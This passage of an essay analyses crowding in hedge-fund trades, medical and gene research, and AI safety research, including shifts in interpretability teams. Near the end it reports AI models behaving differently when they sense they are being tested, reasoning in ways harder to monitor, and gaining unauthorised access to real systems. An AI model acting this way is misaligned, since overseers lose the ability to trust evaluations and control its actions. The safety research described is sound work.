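| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund with the larger positions would have gained slightly on Monday and lost only 1.7% over the week if it had kept them the same size throughout. It would have lost about 8% if it had halved them on Wednesday night, and about 25% if it had sold everything on Thursday night. Most of the losses therefore came from selling before Friday. But many managers had little choice, because their losses had exceeded the limits that they or their lenders had set.

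Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when somebody had to sell one or more large portfolios quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Selling the shares a quant fund owned lowered their prices, and buying back the shares it had sold short raised theirs, so every other fund with similar positions lost money on both. Those funds then cut their own positions to limit their risk, which made the losses worse. The rebound supports this account, since prices would probably not have recovered so fast if the companies' prospects had changed. The losses were also heaviest in some groups of medium-sized companies. Quant funds had most reason to trade these, because the largest companies offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk.

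The funds held similar positions without having agreed to, because they studied the same historical data, found the same patterns and often used the same commercial software to control their risks. The strategy had also become less profitable. Before trading costs, the simulated version earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Competition, better trading technology and calmer markets all contributed to the decline. To earn as much in 2007 as in 1998, a fund needed positions about four and a half times as large for each dollar of capital. Few people seem to have realised how crowded the strategy was.

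This explanation rests on indirect evidence, and Khandani and Lo called it tentative. In a later paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data to date the selling more precisely. They found a 45-minute burst of selling on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on Monday August 6, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They also concluded that, starting that Wednesday, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew money, which would have left fewer buyers for anyone who had to sell.

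A similar chain of sales had brought down Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that bet on differences between bond prices. After Russia defaulted on its government bonds on August 17, 1998, investors rushed into the safest bonds and the differences widened. Funds with such bets faced margin calls that forced them to sell, which deepened their losses. Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million on August 21, and a consortium rescued it in late September.

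The simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress in 1998. Khandani and Lo suggest that trouble elsewhere reached it in 2007 because by then more firms held both risky loans and quant portfolios, more money followed the strategy, and funds borrowed more. A crowd's risk may therefore depend on what else its members own as well as how many there are.

### How economists measure a crowd

Investors hide much of what they do, so economists look for traces of it in prices. Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, reasoned that when many momentum investors trade the same shares at once, those shares will move together more than news about the companies can explain. Each month they took the tenth of American shares that had risen most over the past year and the tenth that had fallen most. After removing movements shared with the company's industry or the whole market, and those typical of small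 companies or cheap shares, they measured how closely each share's weekly returns still followed those of its group. From 1965 the correlation averaged 0.09, where 1 means moving in perfect step, and ranged from 0.04 to 0.24.

High correlation predicted lower returns for anyone who bought next. Over the following year, the momentum strategy returned 12.7 percentage points less after the most crowded fifth of the period than after the least crowded fifth. Over two years the gap was more than 25 points, which suggests that the crowd had pushed prices too far. The measure predicted nothing between 1927 and 1964, when professional investors owned few shares, and its link with later reversals was stronger for shares that institutions held heavily. Both results fit the idea that professional crowding was responsible, though Lou and Polk can't rule out that an unknown risk explains the pattern.

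Brown, Howard and Lundblad (2022), in *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk*, looked at holdings instead. In a 2019 version that Swedroe (2019) summarised, they studied about 1,500 hedge funds from 2004 to 2016. For each share, they divided the value of the funds' holdings by the value traded on an average day. Chincarini, Lazo Paz and Moneta (2023) compare this measure to the time needed to leave a crowded room, which depends on the number of people and the size of the door. For the average share, hedge funds' holdings rose from 18 days' worth of trading to 26.

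The most crowded fifth of shares returned 11.3% a year and the least crowded fifth 8.5%. If crowding simply used up profits, we might expect the opposite. Hedge funds may have been good at choosing shares, or investors may have earned more for accepting the risk of a rush to sell. In 2008 the crowded shares did much worse than their usual risks would explain, but recovered most of that loss in 2009. Funds with more of their money in the most crowded shares also lost more during the crisis.

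However, a crowded strategy won't necessarily end in a crash like that of August 2007. In *Institutional Crowding and the Moments of Momentum*, Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2017) found no evidence linking institutional crowding to crashes in the momentum strategy. Their data came from institutions' regulatory filings, which omit short positions, so they may have missed part of the crowd. In their theory, crowding causes extreme crashes when investors ignore how others will respond to the same signal. If investors correctly account for those responses, the risk of a crash is no higher than usual.

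The latest episode involved AI shares. According to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), which draws on Goldman Sachs data, hedge funds were net sellers of a basket of about 100 AI-related shares on every trading day from October 8 to 14, after being net buyers since early 2025. Funds that pick individual shares lost 2.9% in the week to October 15, though they were still up 14.3% for the year. On October 15, stock pickers, computer-driven funds and funds that mix several strategies all lost more than 0.8%. That happened three times in 2026 but never between the Covid crash and the end of 2025. Bruno Schneller of the investment firm Erlen said that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme, even when portfolios look very different on paper".

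Crowding was probably not the only cause. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* also cites geopolitical shocks and turbulent credit markets. As in 2007, funds responded to their losses by reducing risk. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reports that they cut their borrowing faster than at any time since March.

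### What research has in common with a crowded trade

A researcher choosing a scenario faces much the same uncertainty as a momentum investor. She sees new posts, new institutes and colleagues changing jobs to prepare for AI by 2028. These people may have evidence she lacks, or they may be reacting to the same few forecasts she has read. She also can't see everyone who chose the same scenario last month, because many of them haven't published yet.

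The quants found the same patterns because they studied the same data with similar methods. People in AI safety, likewise, often start from the same forecasts and rate problems by the same three criteria. Even organisations that do quite different work can make the same bet on timing. One might test models for deception, another draft emergency plans for AI companies and a third lobby the current American administration. All three have made the same bet if most of the value of their work depends on AI research being automated before 2040.

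Whether a crowd corrects itself depends partly on what attracts people to it. Lou and Polk compared momentum investors, who buy shares that have been rising, with value investors, who buy shares that look cheap. When value investors buy, they push the price up, which gives the next value investor less reason to buy. Researchers who look for neglected work resemble value investors, since each new arrival makes the work less neglected. Researchers who take a field's growth as a sign of its importance are more like momentum investors.

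The usual case for short timelines rests partly on scarcity, an argument that weakens whenever someone starts working on the early scenario. It also rests on predictability, danger and urgency, and those arguments are about as strong with 380 people working on that scenario as with 20. Someone persuaded mainly by those three could keep recommending the early scenario long after it had enough people.

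Returns also fall in both settings, but hedge funds could see theirs falling and borrowed money to make up for it. A researcher can't borrow extra working time. An organisation can do something slightly similar by hiring people because it expects grants next year, which leaves it exposed if the money doesn't come.

It is also harder for a whole group to leave a scenario than for one person to. We could adapt the hedge-fund measure by dividing the number of people working on a scenario by the number of suitable jobs that open elsewhere each year. If 350 people work on the early scenario and 25 such jobs open a year, it would take 14 years for everyone to move, even without counting retraining. Any one of them could move this year, so each may feel free to leave even though the group as a whole can't leave quickly.

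### Where the comparison breaks down

The quants at least had a warning in their falling daily profits, even though they responded by borrowing more. Research has no price, so a newcomer can't look up a comparable figure to see that the 381st researcher on the early scenario will add less than the 301st did, and salaries and citations don't show it either. A research field could stay crowded for longer than a market because its members may never see the signs.

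Nobody can correct crowding in research by betting against the popular scenario. A hedge fund that thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, and a large enough sale will offset the purchases of hundreds of enthusiasts. A researcher who thinks too many people work on the early scenario can do little more than work on another one herself. She could bet money that AI will arrive late, but winning wouldn't move anyone to the late scenario unless she spent the winnings on it. A wealthy funder can do more by paying dozens of people to work on something else.

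Departures also have the opposite effect on those who stay. When 80 of the 380 researchers leave the early scenario, each person who remains becomes more useful because less work is duplicated, whereas the remaining holders of a share lose money when 80 funds sell it. Departures from a research area therefore don't lead to more departures in the way that sales of a share lead to more sales.

As in a crowded trade, people leaving a crowded research area could in some cases drive others out. If an institute needs 50 people to function, the first few departures may make the work pointless for everyone else. A funder who withdraws support can have the same effect as a lender who demands repayment. Some AI safety money also depends on the price of AI shares, so a fall in the market could reduce grants for every scenario at once.

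A crowded research field may also waste more than a crowded trade, even though it looks much calmer. In August 2007, much of what panicked sellers lost on Thursday went to the people who bought from them and held on until Friday. When eighty researchers repeat work others have already done, nobody gets the work they could have done on the late scenario instead.

Investors in the same trade have to divide a limited profit, while any number of people can use a reliable test for deception. A second researcher may make the first more productive by finding an error, sharing data or turning a result into a tool. A second investor can help the first by pushing up the price, but the first must sell before the others to keep the gain. Twenty research groups on one problem may therefore be less of a worry than twenty funds in one share, provided the groups build on one another's work rather than repeat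 it.

### Which lessons carry over

Investors' experience gives no general reason to avoid popular choices. Crowded shares earned more on average than uncrowded ones, and the funds that lost money on AI in October 2026 had made far more earlier in the year. Someone who stopped working on AI safety's most popular scenario only because it was popular might well give up the best work available.

A better lesson is to check what different projects assume. A funder could ask each organisation it supports how much its work would be worth if AI research were automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Twenty grants that would all lose most of their value if automation came in 2035 provide little protection against it arriving late, however different their subjects are.

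Counting people would also help, but it may not be enough. In one version of Lou and Polk's theoretical model, momentum investors know exactly how much money is invested in their strategy, yet they still push prices too far because they don't cut back enough when the total is high. Barroso and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because the investors in their model are rational and allow fully for one another. Researchers probably fall somewhere between these two kinds of investor. A published headcount would have little effect if most readers kept working on the same problems.

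The rebound of August 10 suggests that organisations should keep enough money in reserve to avoid changing course in a hurry. If several well-known forecasters push back their predicted dates in the same week, an organisation with a year's funding has time to find out whether they saw new evidence or most of them followed the first. The comparison with 2007 is imperfect, because share prices recovered when the selling stopped, whereas a year that passes without the expected AI is evidence that it will come later. An organisation should respond to that evidence, but it gains little by responding on the same day as everyone else.

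Researchers could also adapt the method behind comomentum, in which Lou and Polk removed the effects of common news before looking for a crowd. A similar study of AI safety would record organisations' plans every few months and estimate how much each plan should have changed in response to published evidence. If the plans still moved together after that adjustment, the organisations would probably be copying one another or relying on the same unwritten assumption.

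## What happened when other research fields crowded?

Medical researchers register their trials and index their papers, so anyone can count how many of them worked on the same question. Sometimes we can also see what harm the crowding did.

### A hundred trials of one drug

Within 100 days of the first reported cases of COVID-19, researchers had registered or published 683 trials of ways to treat or prevent the disease. Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues (2020), in *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that 110 of them (16%) tested the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. None examined social distancing, although it was disrupting billions of lives. The share testing hydroxychloroquine was higher among randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease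 2019* reports that in June 2020, 132 of the 562 randomised trials in an American registry (23%) tested hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine.

The drug was reasonable to try because it was cheap, widely available and active against the virus in laboratory tests. Janiaud and colleagues suspect that press coverage and politicians' enthusiasm added to its appeal, and that many doctors started their own trials because they had no larger one to join.

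Most of these trials were too small. Suppose 20% of hospital patients die and a drug cuts that to 15%. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, a trial needs 906 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The median randomised trial planned to enrol 134 patients in its treatment arms. Even with 134 in each group, it would have had only about a 19% chance of detecting the difference. Running many small trials can also produce false positives. If a drug does nothing and each of a hundred trials has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, there is a 92% chance that at least one will.

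Together, the small trials would have had enough patients. Those planning to enrol fewer than 5,000 people each had a combined target of 75,217, almost as many as the 77,000 in the four largest. Researchers could have pooled the results if the trials had measured the same things and found their patients, but many did neither. In *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials*, Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) examined 500 trials of various treatments and found 63 that differed from an earlier one only in the main outcome. For example, one trial might record the time until death and another the share of patients who died. Among the 112 trials for which Janiaud and colleagues obtained recruitment figures, the median trial had reached 15% of its target by July 2020.

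This crowding happened even though a count of the trials was available. Of the 104 smaller hydroxychloroquine trials, 86 registered after the first very large one, which their organisers could have looked up. Publishing a count of the researchers working on a problem may therefore do little if the people who read it have no better project to work on.

Estimates of the waste depend on the standard used. Janet Woodcock, who led treatment development for the American government's COVID-19 programme, said that only 5% of more than 400 trials were "randomized and adequately powered", according to PharmTech (2021). Hutchinson and colleagues judged 30% of the 194 trials they could fully assess to be informative, meaning that they did not repeat an earlier trial, had a sound design and could recruit enough patients. Only 4% repeated an earlier trial exactly, but 82% resembled one in its patients,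 treatment and phase. The most common design fault was that patients or doctors knew who was receiving the drug. This matters less when the outcome is death, and Britain's RECOVERY trial, one of the most useful of the pandemic, would have failed the same test.

### How RECOVERY settled the question

The RECOVERY trial started recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted their protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. Doctors at 176 hospitals enrolled patients, who were randomly assigned to usual care alone or usual care plus one of four treatments, including hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone, a cheap steroid.

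Drug trials need fewer patients when they share a comparison group. Four separate trials, each with 1,000 people on a drug and 1,000 on usual care, would need 8,000 people, while a single trial of all four drugs would need 5,000. RECOVERY also required little work from busy hospitals. Staff needed 20 minutes of training and filled in a one-page form at the start and again at the end (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025, *Large simple randomized controlled trials*). Much of the remaining data came from national health records.

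The RECOVERY trial stopped assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine on 5 June, eleven weeks after recruitment began. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group (2020) concluded in *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* that the drug did not reduce deaths. According to *Current COVID-19 treatments*, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 assigned to usual care.

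The organisers announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June (*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*). The steroid cut deaths from 25.7% to 22.9% (*Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*). In *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that it saved 650,000 lives worldwide in the second half of 2020, with a range of 130,000 to 1.4 million. They put the cost of the whole trial at about $2.8 million.

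RECOVERY's organisers concentrated patients in one trial but divided them among rival drugs, so the trial is not an argument for putting everyone on the most promising option. An equally large and well-run trial of hydroxychloroquine alone would have missed dexamethasone.

A shared design is not enough if few people join. The DisCoVeRy trial was meant to enrol 3,200 patients across Europe. Janiaud and colleagues note that by mid-June 2020 it had enrolled 758 in France and one elsewhere in Europe.

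Some people in Britain could see the whole research effort and had the authority to influence it. In *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), the UK Chief Medical Officers asked doctors to enrol patients in three national trials. They called it "a wasted opportunity" to give unproven treatments outside a trial to a patient who could have joined one. The UK government's *Making a proposal for COVID-19 therapeutics clinical trials* (2020) describes a single national process, begun in March, for deciding which studies deserved urgent support. An expert panel later advised on which drugs should enter the national trials.

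Even so, RECOVERY enrolled only about 15% of Britain's hospital patients with COVID-19. Glasziou and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that if it had enrolled 50%, it could have reported results two months earlier and saved another 2,880 lives in Britain alone.

The trial also had an independent committee to help decide when to stop. It checked the results about every two weeks and would alert the organisers once the evidence was strong enough to change treatment. In May, many trials of hydroxychloroquine paused after an observational study, later retracted, suggested that the drug was dangerous. The RECOVERY trial's coordinating office says that the committee's chair urgently reviewed the data while the trial was still too small to settle the question. Recruitment continued until early June, when there was enough evidence to stop. The committee helped the organisers avoid stopping too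 early or too late.

### Why researchers return to the same genes

Nobody directs gene research in this way, and researchers have crowded onto the same genes for decades. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined data on human genes from 36 sources. Genes first reported by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. On average, each received about five times as much attention as a gene reported later. Another 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full paper.

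Importance explains only part of this attention. The most-studied genes are three to five times as likely to show certain genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or disease, but they receive about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes.

To look for other explanations, Stoeger and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the number of papers on each gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological features. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the real numbers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Just 15 features gave nearly the same accuracy. They included the gene's length and how much RNA and protein it produces, which affect how easily researchers could study it with older laboratory methods. Adding the number of papers on equivalent genes in other species, such as mice and flies, raised the correlation to 0.87.

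Funding followed a similar pattern. The same approach predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those features alone gave 0.43. These correlations don't prove what caused the spending, but they make it hard to argue that funders were mainly following the evidence on disease.

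Stoeger and colleagues suggest that careers, grants and the supply of laboratory materials help keep researchers on familiar genes. They found signs that working on a little-studied gene may be risky for a junior scientist. Even grants meant for exploratory or innovative research produced the same imbalance, with 5% of genes accounting for half the papers.

Lack of data is now a weak excuse for neglecting a gene. Stoeger and colleagues found information that could help researchers plan experiments on 83% of the genes that had never had a paper of their own. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays* found that little-studied genes often turn up in experiments that scan the whole genome, but that researchers drop them when they summarise and write up the results. Early in the pandemic, genome-wide data pointed to human genes that might matter in COVID-19,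 but *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that scientists had also mostly passed over those not already well studied.

Researchers have good reasons to stay with a familiar gene, because earlier work leaves tools and background knowledge that make the next experiment easier. But this also means that which genes happened to be discovered early can shape a field's research for decades. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* compared well-studied and ignored genes that are active mainly in the brain and found no prominent biological differences between them. It suggests that early discovery and research momentum probably explain the gap in attention. Stoeger and colleagues estimate that studying all human genes sufficiently would take at least another five decades at recent rates.

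### Was the amyloid hypothesis a mistake?

Alzheimer's researchers have argued for years about whether they crowded onto the wrong idea. The amyloid hypothesis is that a build-up of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid causes the decline in memory and thinking, so removing it should slow or prevent the disease. According to *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease*, the field had dozens of unrelated theories until the hypothesis gave it a focus in the 1980s. The hypothesis was also easy to explain to funders and drug companies.

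*Science* published an influential statement of the amyloid cascade hypothesis in 1992. John Hardy, one of its authors, later said it took perhaps a week to write and that he had never meant it as "a tablet of stone". *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis* quotes him as saying he had intended it to generate ideas and provide a framework for research.

Critics say that supporters of the hypothesis came to dominate peer review, which stopped other ideas from developing. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly testimony from people on one side. Testing it would require counting the grant applications for each theory, including the rejected ones, and judging their quality, since a rival theory may have received little money because it was weak.

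The scientific objections to the amyloid hypothesis are easier to check. In one American study, more than 60% of people over 85 had significant amyloid, but fewer than 10% developed dementia. Nearly all the drugs designed to reduce amyloid failed to change the course of the disease much. *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable* argues that supporters should have been readier to give up the hypothesis instead of revising it, for instance by blaming smaller clusters of the protein or assuming a longer delay before symptoms.

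Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis can point to lecanemab and donanemab, two later drugs that remove amyloid and have modestly slowed decline in people with early Alzheimer's disease. If everyone had abandoned the hypothesis after the first failures, patients might not have these drugs. But Wood (2023), in *Failure of current Alzheimer's disease hypotheses*, calls lecanemab's efficacy limited and points to the risk of small bleeds in the brain.

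The drugs' success makes it harder to claim that amyloid was a dead end, but we can't tell whether the field divided its money well without knowing what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. Researchers have since broadened their search. *Fallacies in Neuroscience*, though sharply critical of the amyloid hypothesis, reports that more and more alternatives are being developed and tested.

How long the field should have persisted depends on how strongly each failure counted against the hypothesis. Suppose researchers begin 80% confident in the hypothesis, and ten drugs then fail. If each drug had only a 20% chance of working even if the hypothesis was right, perhaps because patients received it too late, their confidence should fall to 30%. That would justify moving a lot of money but not all of it. If each drug had a 50% chance, their confidence should fall below 1%. People who disagree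 about how good the drugs were can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same ten failures. If researchers had stated those chances before each trial, they would have found it harder to explain every failure away.

### When no trial can settle the dispute

Planning for advanced AI has least in common with the COVID-19 trials. RECOVERY could test four treatments at once on different patients and count deaths 28 days later, but nobody can repeat the same year with different preparations to see which work best. Researchers can organise shared tests of particular tools, such as methods for catching a deceptive AI model, and agree in advance what would count as failure. These tests would show whether a tool works on existing models, but not whether to prepare for advanced AI in 2027 or in 2045.

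Gene research is a closer match to AI safety. Today's AI models resemble the genes that scientists found first, because researchers already have tools for studying them and colleagues who understand the results. Researchers working on a slower scenario often have no system to experiment on. But a laboratory can study an ignored gene now and may discover that it matters, while someone preparing for AI in 2045 may have to wait until then to learn whether her work was useful.

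Of the three cases, the amyloid dispute is probably the closest to AI safety. In both fields, people work for years on a theory that may be partly right, and they can revise it when its predictions fail. Someone who expected AI to transform the world by 2027 can move the date to 2029 and keep the same plans. The new date may be reasonable, as may some revisions of the amyloid hypothesis.

Timeline forecasts have the advantage that we can check them as time passes. Suppose we give equal weight to two views, one that transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving each year and one that it has a 4% chance. After two years without it, the first view should have only about a 28% chance of being right. That is a quick correction compared with Alzheimer's research, but it works only if people stated their yearly chances beforehand. It also comes two years after some of the slow work should have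 begun, and if the first view is right, people may find out too late to change plans.

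## How concentrated is AI safety in fact?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people in AI safety are preparing for each scenario, though Delaney has called for such a count. Without one, even people who know the field well disagree about which way it leans. Ord wrote in *Broad timelines* that the professionals already working on the arrival of advanced AI hedge strongly against it coming early, and may even have begun to bet on an early arrival. He wasn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing. He mentioned as evidence that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones.

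The number of appeals to work on a scenario is an unreliable guide to how many people work on it. Someone who thinks the field neglects a scenario has more reason to write about it than someone who is satisfied, so many appeals could even mean that too few people are working on it. One prolific writer can also write ten appeals while a hundred researchers on slow projects write none.

Michael Dickens took the opposite view in a reply to Ord's essay, arguing that the field hedges poorly against early AI because people who study problems other than alignment rarely ask how to solve them quickly. His earlier post, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), lists problems that would remain even if AI systems pursued the intended aims, such as permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and humanity's gradual loss of influence. Dickens argues that the usual response,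 writing a research agenda and funding people to explore it, won't work if transformative AI arrives within a decade. He had seen "approximately zero" reports on these problems that considered short timelines, and the best answer he knew of was to pause AI development.

Ord and Dickens could both be right, because they may be looking at different people. Suppose half the field tests today's models in case AI arrives in 2028, and the other half writes agendas on AI welfare that would take until 2040 to complete. Counting only dates would make this field look balanced, but nobody would be doing slow work on alignment or have a plan for AI welfare if AI arrives in 2028. A useful census would therefore record both the problem each person works on and the date the work is for.

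### Counts of people, papers and posts

Existing counts sort work by team or method. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts from its alignment team, 39 from the team that stress-tests its models and 35 from the interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. Another 108 came from the teams for economics, engineering, science and societal impacts. The posts span several years and range from short notes to the results of a year's work, so the totals are a poor measure of team size. They also don't separate work on the models of 2027 from work on the models of 2040.

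*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a December 2025 guide to the field's research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, which uses fairly simple tools to solve particular safety problems. Its *Reverse engineering* entry estimates that 100 to 200 are pursuing the more ambitious goal of fully working out a network's mechanisms, which makes that group between 1.7 and 6.7 times as large. The two groups total 130 to 260 people, which fits interviewer Robert Wiblin's description of mechanistic interpretability as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

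That would be 12 to 24% of the roughly 1,100 people who worked full time on AI safety in 2025, although the review may include academics whom that total leaves out. The entry on reverse engineering also lists its "target case" as the worst case, which is the closest any of these counts comes to a scenario. This appears to mean that the work is for a world where alignment turns out to be very hard, and such a world could arrive in 2027 or in 2045.

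The most careful count is an older one, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024). They searched company websites and a preprint server for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept 80 papers on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the topic that fitted it best.

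| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Models that misbehave on purpose, for study | 1 | 1% |
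| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The top two topics account for 50 of the 80 papers. The papers are about as concentrated as they would be if the companies had divided them equally among four topics and ignored the other seven. But that figure depends heavily on how the topics are defined. The human feedback group combines at least four techniques, and if its 31 papers were split equally among four topics, the equivalent number would rise from four to about eight. Counting work by scenario would raise the same problem, because a field that looks crowded when its work is sorted into "before 2030" and "after 2030" may look well spread when sorted by year.

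Companies may also favour a topic for reasons unrelated to timelines. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend, so even a company that cared only about sales would have reason to study it. The count also leaves out research that companies chose not to publish, which may include safety methods that would help a competitor or an attacker.

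Delaney and colleagues expected that research on deliberately misbehaving models might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics supported it. But two years later, by May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues were testing Anthropic's latest auditing tool on such a model (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated when AI would arrive, and the 91 forum users named the people whose timelines they trust. Neither survey shows which arrival date the respondents' own work is for. Someone who expects AI in 2045 may still prepare for it to arrive in 2028 because she thinks she has more leverage in that case.

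### Two teams that stopped trying to explain everything

Two leading interpretability teams changed direction a year apart and published their reasons. Both had once hoped to explain neural networks completely. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared this aim to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wanted to achieve it before models became overwhelmingly powerful, so even this ambitious aim was partly a race against the early arrival of such models.

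On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team would instead choose problems that mattered for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. It would measure progress on a concrete task with today's models, such as finding a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

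Disappointing results were one reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are additional models trained to break a network's activity into separate concepts. The autoencoders' technical scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell what the improvement meant. Results on practical tasks were mixed. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built with sparse autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better, but this proved mostly false. The tools were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

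When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. A small team under Jack Lindsey compared the model's responses to a single pair of prompts and found a pattern of internal activity linked to this awareness. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, a more complex method that researchers had spent years developing, did no better.

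Timing was another reason Nanda and colleagues changed their method. They wanted their work to pay off within about ten years, and especially valued results within two to five, because they thought short timelines were the most important to influence (the leverage argument). They added that today's models are better stand-ins for the dangerous systems of a near future than for those of a distant one (the predictability argument). But they said they would favour quick feedback from experiments even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away, so their change of method doesn't prove that they had bet on it arriving soon.

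One commenter objected that choosing research this way steers people away from the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and asked readers to imagine them considering only plans that would work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accepted that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though they disagreed among themselves about how much. But they thought curiosity-driven work already had more than its share of researchers because so many enjoy it.

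Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that over the past year it had moved from a long-term effort to understand networks fully towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Counting from December 2026, the 18 months end in June 2028. The team also continued some basic research on how models think and how their training carries over to new situations.

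Most of the reasons Lindsey gave concern models that already exist. Safety teams often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Inspecting a model's internal activity is one way to make up for this.

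Researchers also needed to explain real misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

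New tools made such questions easier to answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped them find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms had proved difficult, which gave researchers another reason to prefer practical work over that more ambitious goal.

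### Did they follow each other or the evidence?

Anthropic probably did not simply copy DeepMind, because Lindsey's team had already used its simple method on Sonnet 4.5 when DeepMind's post appeared, and the post uses that work as its main example. Nanda and colleagues thank Lindsey and others at Anthropic for comments on their drafts, and include him among those who made the same points earlier. Any influence between the two teams ran at least partly from Anthropic to DeepMind.

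The incidents of summer 2026 don't explain the start of Anthropic's change either, because the work on Sonnet 4.5 came more than six months before them, though they may have sped up the change.

The two teams also discussed their reasons and results, which people in an information cascade can't do. Each had tried the ambitious approach for itself. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes similar disappointments across the field. Methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model got different maps. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. Several groups could reasonably change course after running into such problems.

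But evidence that an approach is disappointing doesn't show how many people should leave it. Nanda and colleagues asked whether reverse engineering was overcrowded and said it was hard to tell. The estimates in the Shallow Review suggest that they were moving from the larger group to the smaller one, which would have reduced any crowding. The smaller group may have caught up by the time Anthropic announced its change. If the larger group had 100 people in 2025 and the smaller had 60, only 20 had to switch to make them equal. Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate.

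The two changes therefore look mainly like a shared response to evidence, but they could still lead to herding if other teams adopt the same approach without asking how many already have. Newcomers may be especially likely to do this. Nanda and colleagues describe three projects they supervised at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and a fourth that Lindsey supervised. A student there could learn the practical approach from either company's team and conclude that two independent groups recommend it, although the groups had been discussing it with each other.

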